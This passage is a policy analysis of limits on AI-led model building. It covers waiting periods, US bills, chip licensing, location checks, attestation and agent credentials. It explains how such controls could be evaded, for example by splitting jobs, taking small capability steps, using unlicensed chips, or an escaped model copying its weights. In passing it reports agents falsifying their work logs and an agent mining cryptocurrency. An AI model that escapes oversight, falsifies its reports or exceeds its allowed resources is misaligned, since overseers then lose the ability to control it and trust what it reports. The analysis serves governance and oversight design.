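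### How many generations fit in a year

If each generation takes *b* days of AI-led work and the new model must then wait *w* days before it can help build the next one, 365/(*b* + *w*) generations fit in a year. The table uses three invented build times.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 15 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
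| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If each generation takes 30 days to build, a 60-day wait cuts the number of generations by two-thirds. If each takes 180 days, which is closer to how companies have worked until now, a 60-day wait cuts the number by only a quarter, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would make hardly any difference. However fast building gets, a 60-day wait limits the total to about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait limits it to about 26.

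This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Suppose the first successor takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without waits, the build times add up to less than 360 days however many successors there are. Real training runs couldn't shrink to nothing, but people fear this kind of runaway. With a 60-day wait after each model, only seven successors would be ready within two years, compared with 27 for a 14-day wait.

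The calculation counts the links in a chain of models, each of which helped to make the next, rather than the total number of models. Older models can keep working during the wait, so a company that started a new build every 30 days could still finish 12 models a year under a 60-day rule. Those models would form three parallel chains of about four links each.

The company also loses less time during the wait if it can use older models. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose the newest model doubles the speed of research and the previous one multiplies it by 1.8. Using the older model for 60 days would then put the company only six days behind, and using it for 14 days would put it about a day and a half behind. If the newest model multiplied the speed by five and the previous one by two, a 60-day wait would put the company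 36 days behind. So the rule slows steady progress only a little but slows sudden jumps much more, and those jumps are the best reason for having it.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and objected that they would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, 2026). He seems right that the plan would leave room for progress to speed up a great deal.

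In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Whether waits would add that much time depends on their length and on how many generations remain before that point. If all work on new models stops during the waits and 12 generations remain, 60-day waits add about two years and 14-day waits add five and a half months. If only four generations remain, 60-day waits add eight months and 14-day waits add eight weeks. If older models keep working on new ones during the waits, the gain would be smaller in every case.

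### Licences and bans

Under a licensing rule, a company can't go ahead until the regulator approves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. But a company can use a model for research without releasing it. Sellitto said that the leading companies' internal models are sometimes a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about. If each model takes 30 days to build, a company could build two more generations in that time before applying for a licence.

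The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, comes closest to controlling the building of more capable systems. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A waiting period would be one way to limit the rate of growth in capabilities.

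Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser. The original version, from July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This standard works badly for a chain of successors, because each model might be only slightly riskier than the last and no single step would look like an imminent catastrophe. The revised version would still let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

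Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system that existed. Other advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

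Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September. When the sponsors introduced it later that month, they defined superintelligence differently. Their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions as well as a competent person arguably already meets the earlier definition, so the ban might have required the agency to destroy products that people use every day.

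Both definitions depend on what a system can do, not on who built it. A sufficiently weak model would fall outside the permanent ban even if an AI built it without any human help. Casar added that the bill would halt other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". After the pause, the bill would also require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

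Representative Ro Khanna planned to introduce a narrower, temporary ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan 2026, *Civilizational extinction risk*). It would cover AI that can improve itself and change its own objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Developers who knowingly deployed an "unauthorized system" could face criminal penalties, which suggests that an agency would eventually authorise some systems.

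| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would lift the restriction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to build later ones | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends them | Essay, 30 November 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | A federal licence | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities and research without enough human oversight | Staying within limits that CAISI sets | Discussion draft |
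| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | Nothing for superintelligence, and federal rules for the rest | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | AI that improves itself without human input | Federal safeguards | Announced in late September 2026 |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though they will have more allies by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. The Democrats would need about 30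 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Even a law that passed quickly might come late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If each system took 30 days to build its successor and started without waiting, 18 generations could be built in 18 months.

### When does help with coding become building a successor?

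All of these rules except the licence for release need a way to distinguish building a successor from ordinary help, such as correcting a typo in training code. The phrases "instead of humans" and "without human input" don't solve this problem, because an engineer who glances at the AI's plan and clicks "approve" has given human input.

Anthropic separates research by purpose. Work meant to make future models more capable must wait, but safety work can go ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critique, objects that the company itself decides which category work belongs to. The two categories often overlap. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks on which a model trains) to improve alignment. Better data and practice tasks are also among the main ways to make a model more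 capable.

More awkwardly, the exemption for safety work lets a new model immediately start writing its successor's safety tests and marking the answers. If flaws pass from one model to the next, this is among the work where an unexamined model could do the most damage. The exemption has a good reason behind it, since the newest model may be the best at finding faults, and barring it would slow the work that the wait is for. A narrower exemption would keep most of the benefit by letting the new model look for faults in existing systems straight away, but not help to train or test its successor until the wait was over.

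Another problem is deciding when the waiting period should start. A long training run produces usable versions of the model, called checkpoints, before it finishes. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a nearly finished checkpoint could spend the month before that helping to design the next model. A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the last, four steps of 3% would add up to more than 12% without triggering it. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would prevent this.

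Purpose and capability are both matters of judgement, so it may be better to regulate something that leaves a record. Before each large training run, a named person could sign a list of the models that contributed code, data or marks, with the date each finished training. A 60-day rule would then require every model on the list to have been at least 60 days old when it contributed. National Law Review similarly suggests documented human approval before a model builds its successor, and a senior person who answers for the system. Under such a rule, the engineer still could not use a newer model to correct the typing error, but could use an older one.

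A list of contributors doesn't show how much they understood of what they signed. A bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would at least collect evidence on this. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask companies how much AI development work they had done without human review. Harrigan's office said participation in federal evaluations would remain voluntary, so a company could avoid the question by declining to take part.

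### Checking what happens inside a company

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently see whether it keeps to its 14 days, and Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the six-week delay. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale, also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

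Sellitto accepted that a legal waiting period would need a means of verification. The company's servers could record which model answered each request, and an evaluator could fairly easily check those records for a model still in its waiting period. Checking what the work was for is harder, but the evaluator could read a sample. If 1% of a new model's work sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 300 sessions would include at least one breach about 95% of the time. The evaluator would have to recognise the breach, though, and the records would have to come from the servers rather than the agents, since OpenAI's agents falsified their work logs in July.

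All this depends on how much access evaluators have. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with some. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but thinks the companies aren't fully keeping it, because they have trade secrets to protect. Anyone checking a waiting period would need to see the research itself, which is what a company most wants to hide from its rivals. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would at least not depend on the company for their next contract.

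A total ban is easier to check in one respect, because an inspector who finds a prohibited training run doesn't have to find out which models worked on it or when. But she still has to decide whether the system would count as superintelligent, preferably before it is finished.

### Rivals who don't wait

Schiff doubts that voluntary restraint can last because there is "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Each company would prefer that they all wait, but each gains by going ahead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

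A law would bind every company in the United States, but not those in China. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. Suppose it is six months, both sides need 30 days to build a model, and only the Americans have to wait for permission. The Americans start six generations ahead. With a 60-day wait, they finish one generation every 90 days while their rivals finish three, so they lose the lead after 270 days. With a 14-day wait, the lead lasts about 19 months. If a model takes 180 days to build, the lead is only one generation, but it lasts nearly two years even with 60-day waits. The rule therefore erodes the lead faster as AI does more of the building and build times shorten, which is also when the danger it addresses is greatest.

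These figures are probably too pessimistic about the lead, because they leave out the work that older models do during the wait. Amodei would also try to slow China down by restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he wants better protection against the theft of models. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the problem is manageable. But a rival that steals a finished model gains the progress of all the earlier generations at once, so a lead is worth little without good security. Anthropic's decision to spend part of its six weeks protecting its weights therefore looks sensible.

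Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere. An American ban needs such agreements more than a 60-day waiting period does, because a waiting period would make the country fall behind gradually, while a ban would let anyone who continued overtake it.

### Too weak, or harmful?

In the release that Orlando Advocate reprints, Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to brake. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to licensing, which depends on reliable tests. It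 has less force against a fixed waiting period, because the official enforcing it checks dates and doesn't certify safety. But it applies again when an agency must decide whether to extend the wait.

Amodei answers those who want a halt by arguing that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. The argument about authoritarian states doesn't apply to a pause that everybody joins. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause, and complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely.

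Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Anthropic's proposals but distrusts the company, because the only federal bill it has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the law that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Other critics think the plan would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls it "Skynet with a press office", after the machine villain of the *Terminator* films. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it, and that rules written for companies with many lawyers will keep newcomers out. A waiting period gives officials less discretion than a licence does, and it places little burden on a small company if it applies only to models that advance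 the frontier. A newcomer that reached the frontier might suffer more than an established company, because it would have no recent model of its own to use during the wait.

Trump's objection is that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A licence that took a year to obtain might well ruin a company that depends on selling its newest model. But the waiting period restricts only the developer's own use of a new model for research on the next one. The developer could still sell the model during that time, for example to a hospital that uses it to read scans.

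## Enforcement through chips and data centres

A company could secretly ignore a waiting period, and an escaped copy of a model wouldn't apply for permission. But both need chips, so most plans for enforcing rules on AI start with compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is detectable because large amounts of it need buildings and electricity. Ten thousand data-centre chips and their cooling draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes. It is excludable, meaning governments can keep people from getting it, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make fairly advanced chips. It is quantifiable because anyone with the right records can add up computing operations (FLOP), whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous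 a model is.

All of this applies to large amounts. No satellite can spot a single graphics card in a bedroom, and shops sell them to anyone.

### Who is renting the chips

Many AI developers rent compute from cloud providers. For billing, these providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. An identity check also establishes who the customer is, who owns the company and what it wants the chips for. Banks make similar checks before opening an account. If a customer lacks the necessary permission, the provider can suspend the account. In AISI's 2025 tests, an identity check was one of the few barriers that stopped the models tested.

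The United States began requiring a version of this on 19 November 2026, under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

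The rule also covers chips that are already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later starts providing this kind of access must get authorisation first, and a supplier must treat a data centre's failure to provide enough information about its customers as a red flag. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the authorisation requirement covers access used to train models that go to these companies.

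This is a permission regime for compute, but it depends on the customer's nationality, so an American company needs no licence to let a model copy itself. The threshold is also much better suited to controlling training than copying. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But even at a tenth of their top speed, they could run about 10,000 instances of a model with 70 billion weights, each generating 50 tokens a second.

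The rule loosened the law on copying by formally removing an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and BIS had never enforced. A court might narrow the rule's new controls on compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations.

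Identity checks work badly when a customer divides a job among several providers, as money launderers divide deposits to stay below a reporting limit. The BIS rule counts linked data centres together if they work as one system, but unrelated providers would have to compare records to notice a divided job. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The checks also miss companies that own their chips, because they don't go through a provider.

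### Where the chips are

A chip register would cover owners as well as renters. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip an identity number, and its owners would have to report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped it. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the count with the register. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way, though uranium is easier to detect at a border because it is radioactive.

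A register records where a chip is supposed to be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check where it really is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a round trip there takes nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy, so the method needs a server reasonably close to each group of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

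Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company markets to customers as a management tool, already estimates where processors are from network delays and other data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

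Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

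The Chip Security Act may turn out to be weaker than it sounds. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March would have accepted periodic audits, without requiring tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The blogger Laiba Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move things out beforehand.

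The chip industry's trade group called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement makes it hard to argue that rough tracking is infeasible. Tracking also looks cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require about $12 million in spending up to 2031.

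These measures help against smuggling but do much less to enforce a rule about copying, because a chip that is where it should be can still run unapproved copies of an AI system.

### What the chips connect to and run

A chip could also have a built-in list of the other chips it may exchange data with at high speed. Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so a short list would make such training very slow. One American proposal would have limited traffic with chips outside an approved group to a gigabyte a second.

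However, developers are learning to train models with much less traffic. Ansari cites models of up to ten billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At a gigabyte a second, sending ten billion weights at two bytes each takes 20 seconds, less than 1% of that interval. It is unclear whether this kind of training can keep up with the frontier. The limit would barely slow copying, because the 140-gigabyte file for a larger model would transfer in under two and a half minutes, and the model would then run inside a single group.

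Attestation is a way to prove what a chip has run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When software starts, the chip calculates its fingerprint and signs it with the key. The fingerprint is a short number that would be completely different if even one weight had changed. A regulator can then compare it with a list of approved models without seeing the weights. Attestation suits a rule that covers variants of approved models, since a fine-tuned model has a new fingerprint and would need its own approval. It might also have exposed the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's ROME agent, because mining software wouldn't be on the approved list for a training cluster.

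But a fingerprint identifies only files that somebody has already examined. An unfamiliar fingerprint could belong to a weather model or to a slightly altered copy of a dangerous model. The permission-giver would have to either block every unfamiliar file, which would greatly inconvenience researchers, or let some through.

The H100 can already sign reports of this kind, which cloud providers use to reassure customers about security. When Ansari reviewed the technology in April, the reports did not yet cover work spread over many chips, though Nvidia had said a later generation would. Other researchers want developers to prove how they trained a model. The developer would save snapshots of the weights during training, and an inspector would repeat a few short stretches to see whether the results matched. No system can yet do this at the scale of a frontier model.

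### One licence from request to renewal

A compute licence would combine some of these checks with a limit on work. It is a signed, expiring authorisation without which a chip will not perform more than a set amount. Suppose a company has permission to train a model on 10,000 chips in one data centre. The designs differ in detail, but for each chip the process would go roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the permission-giver along with its identity number.
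2. The permission-giver's computer finds the chip in the register, checks its location and confirms that the company's permission is still valid. It then signs a message containing the random number and an allowance of, say, 10²⁰ FLOP.
3. A circuit on the chip checks the signature, and the chip starts work.
4. A meter subtracts each operation from the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.
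6. To avoid this, the chip sends a new random number in good time and gets a new licence. Nobody can reuse the old licence, because it contains the old number.

The signature depends on a pair of keys. The permission-giver keeps the private key, which creates signatures. Every chip contains the matching public key, which can only check them, so taking a chip apart doesn't reveal how to issue licences. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each check the licence separately. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

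The private key could belong to the chipmaker, a government agency or an international body, and some designs would require signatures from most of a group of governments. Nvidia is technically the easiest choice, since it already builds keys into its chips, but a company that sells chips has little reason to refuse its customers. The holder must guard the key extremely well, because in the design with many small circuits, the public key is a permanent part of the chip. Anyone who stole the private key could license every such chip, and the only complete remedy would be to replace the chips.

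An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so at full speed it uses up 10²⁰ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If ten million chips each renew once a day, the permission-giver receives about 116 requests a second. An ordinary server can easily handle that, since it can sign thousands of messages a second. If an official spent one minute on each request, it would take about 21,000 officials working eight hours every day.

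Renewal can therefore be automatic, but people could not judge each request. They would decide whether to allow a training run or a data centre, and a computer would then renew every licence that fitted the decision until somebody withdrew it. The training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example would use 63,000 licences but might involve only one human decision. The system would therefore depend on the alertness of the people who could withdraw permission. With one-day licences, a regulator could have stopped OpenAI's tests last summer within about a day of deciding to, but the chips' licences would have kept being renewed until somebody made that decision.

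Shorter licences make a withdrawal take effect sooner, but they also make a breakdown of the signing service more damaging. A rogue data centre with monthly licences could carry on for a month, while with one-day licences a two-day outage could stop every chip that depends on the service, including those that run a hospital's software. If the meter counts only the work a chip does, an idle chip keeps its whole allowance, so an owner could hold some chips in reserve. Preventing this requires an expiry date as well, which means the chip needs a clock that the owner can't stop.

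A licence meant to control copying would have to stop an unlicensed chip almost completely. RAND researchers described a scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance. That would ruin a training run, since 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. But a chip that normally performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would still perform 10¹³, and a model with 70 billion weights needs only about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. In theory, the slowed chip could generate about 70 tokens a second if the model fitted in its memory, enough to run one copy.

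### The case for metered permission

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to use controls like these to prevent superintelligence. In "How to not build AGI", from *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that it is far easier to limit how much computation complicated software gets than to limit what it can do, which seems almost impossible. If each licence covers only a small amount of work, a model needs more or less continuous approval, and the authority can turn it off by withholding the next licence.

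An expiring licence is attractive because the machines stop unless the permission-giver keeps approving them, whereas an ordinary off-switch requires somebody to notice a problem, find the machines and act. An escaped system that nobody could find would still run out of allowance if it were on licensed chips. Aguirre also argues that licensing needn't be very intrusive, because it would affect only a handful of large companies and regulators could see how much a chip had done without seeing the data or the model. Few phone owners object to the hardware already in their phones that accepts only approved operating systems.

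Aguirre proposes caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP a second on the speed at which a system runs. These caps limit how powerful one system may become but leave room for many copies. The speed cap equals 100,000 H100s at full speed, which could in theory run about 14 million instances of a model with 70 billion weights. He separately suggests that governments ban the development of self-replicating and evolving systems.

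He concedes that the caps will get harder to maintain as hardware becomes cheaper, that better algorithms may require lower caps, and that people will worry about surveillance. But he thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version.

### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms is less optimistic about the hardware. The table gives its ratings for the main ones.

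| Mechanism | What it can establish | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much each customer used | In use |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Possible now |
| Recognising training from power use and network traffic | That a job is probably training | Works where the operator cooperates |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting | Possible soon |
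| Chip register | Where a chip should be | Possible soon |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Possible soon |
| Attestation | What software a chip has run | Commercial versions exist, but a version fit for regulators needs research |
| Metering, expiring licences and off-switches | How much work a chip has done, with the power to stop it | Needs research and new chips |
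| Licences that several parties must sign | That all of them agreed | Speculative |

Aguirre and Ansari disagree less than it seems, because the answer depends on whom the controls have to stop. H100 chips already have counters that track operations, and a company willing to comply could report the totals fairly soon. But the counters are meant for finding faults, and the owner's software can interfere with them, so the totals would be weak evidence if the company wanted to cheat.

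For rules within one country, Ansari finds that regulators can mostly work with what exists or soon will: billing records, identity checks, recognition of training, and licences in the ordinary legal sense. The government already has authority over the companies and can fine them for lying. (The paper also puts attestation in this group, which sits oddly with its own rating.)

Treaties are harder to enforce, because rival states won't trust each other's claims. They need metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, which are among the least developed mechanisms. Inspections are the main exception. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, the hardware would be widespread some time between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments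 can require new circuits only while a few firms make the best chips, and the paper suggests that this leverage could end by about 2032 or last until about 2036. Those dates are guesses, and the ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

### Copying, training or ordinary use?

Even a perfect meter would count operations without showing what they were for. Copying is the hardest act to detect this way, because duplicating a file takes almost no arithmetic. The weights could leave a data centre without using any of the allowance. The copy uses compute only once it starts running, and its activity then looks like any other customer's use of the same model. Running it also takes little compute. In theory, one licence for 10²⁰ FLOP would let a single instance write 50 tokens a second for more than five months.

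Training has a more distinctive pattern. Ansari cites classifiers that identify training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, although nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to hide it. That accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It will flag 950 training jobs and 4,950 others, so about five out of six alarms are false. Checking only the very largest jobs would help, because there are few enough of them for someone to ask the customer about each one.

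Training a model and using it to answer customers are also becoming more alike in how they use chips. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, and on the chip this looks a lot like answering customers. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without more training, by giving it more computing time for each answer.

Chips are even less able to detect what a computation is for. A chip does practically the same work when a model writes training code for its successor as when the same model writes code for a bank. Chips therefore can't enforce a waiting period, which would still need evaluators to read the records.

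### Old chips, small models and tampering

Millions of chips without licence circuits are already in use. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, the old chips would make up half the stock after one year and a sixteenth after four. Most of the old chips would still work, though, and buyers who wanted to avoid the meter might pay extra for them. A legal rule can cover old chips, as the BIS rule does, if the authorities know who has them. Software could also add location checks to some of them.

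Open-weight models on home computers are a bigger gap. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model without data-centre chips, and even a television box can run one slowly. Governments could require meters in every laptop and games console, but this would affect hundreds of millions of people to catch very few rule-breakers. Ansari cites a warning that metering thresholds low enough to block small AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

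The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. If it halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10²³ within five years to keep covering models of that ability. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. A single threshold can't both rise with the largest training runs and keep covering every model with abilities once considered dangerous.

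Fine-tuning falls below any plausible threshold. Training a model with 70 billion weights on another 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of what one daily licence allows. Developers can also train a much smaller model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

Chip-based enforcement also has to withstand tampering. Ansari expects companies that only want to avoid the rules to look for software flaws, which manufacturers can mostly guard against with existing methods. A well-funded criminal group might attack the hardware itself. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat any single chip, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips, and altering them one by one would be far too slow. A weakness built into every chip at the factory would be much more serious.

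The paper therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering when an inspector examines them, since tamper-proof chips may be unattainable. This standard is sensible for training, because a large run takes weeks or months and an inspector who discovers the tampering halfway through can still stop it. It is much weaker for copying, because the copy may have been gone for weeks by the time the inspector arrives.

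### Which acts chip controls can reach

Suppose licences covered 99% of the world's ten million best AI chips. The other 100,000 would be scattered among many owners, and gathering enough of them for a frontier training run would be slow, expensive and fairly conspicuous. Chip controls therefore work best on large training runs. A single country can already control most of the large runs on its territory through identity checks, billing records and inspections, and a treaty could do the same later if the new hardware works.

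The same 100,000 chips would be plenty for an escaped model. If each installation took two chips, they could run 50,000 installations, which could be in different countries and never communicate. Chip controls can limit how many instances run on licensed hardware and how far an escaped lineage spreads. They can't stop anyone from copying the weights, and the limit on spread is low only if the controls cover almost all chips.

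Controls on chips and data centres mostly cannot enforce limits on creating sub-agents or spending money. A chip can run one agent or 50 sub-agents with the same weights and much the same pattern of work, and its meter does not record who requested the sub-agents or whether an agent made a payment. An agent that spends $10,000 of its user's money on machine parts may use less compute than one that summarises emails all afternoon.

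## Enforcement through agent registration and spending limits

The shops, banks and cloud providers that agents deal with may be able to enforce rules that chips can't. They would turn away any agent that couldn't show who is responsible for it, what it is allowed to do and how much it may spend.

### What a supplier would check

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $100 on machine parts. She registers the agent, and the registry issues a credential, a short signed file that the agent presents whenever it deals with someone. The file names the agent, the person responsible for it, the acts it may perform, its budget and an expiry date. A purchase would then go roughly like this:

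1. The agent sends the supplier an order with its credential, and signs the order with a private key to show that the credential is its own.
2. The supplier's computer checks both signatures and the expiry date, and asks the registry whether anyone has withdrawn the credential.
3. It checks that buying machine parts is among the permitted acts.
4. It asks a ledger, which records the agent's payments, to set the price aside. The ledger does this only if enough of the $100 remains.
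5. The supplier ships the part, and the ledger records the money as spent.

The ledger must check the balance and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise it could approve two $80 orders sent at the same moment against a $100 balance. The agent must also be unable to alter the ledger, since OpenAI's agents falsified their own work logs last summer.

The credential must describe the agent that is actually running, but an agent can change after it is approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a new software package can then do anything the package can do, so its approved identity no longer describes it. One remedy is to tie the credential to a fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels the credential until somebody approves the agent again.

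An agent's memory changes with almost every task, so a credential tied to a fingerprint that includes memory would lapse too often to be useful. Leaving memory out of the fingerprint would fix this, but an agent could then become more capable through its notes while its credential stayed valid. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, later copies got much better at setting up a model on new machines just by reading notes from earlier ones.

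### Why limit money as well as compute

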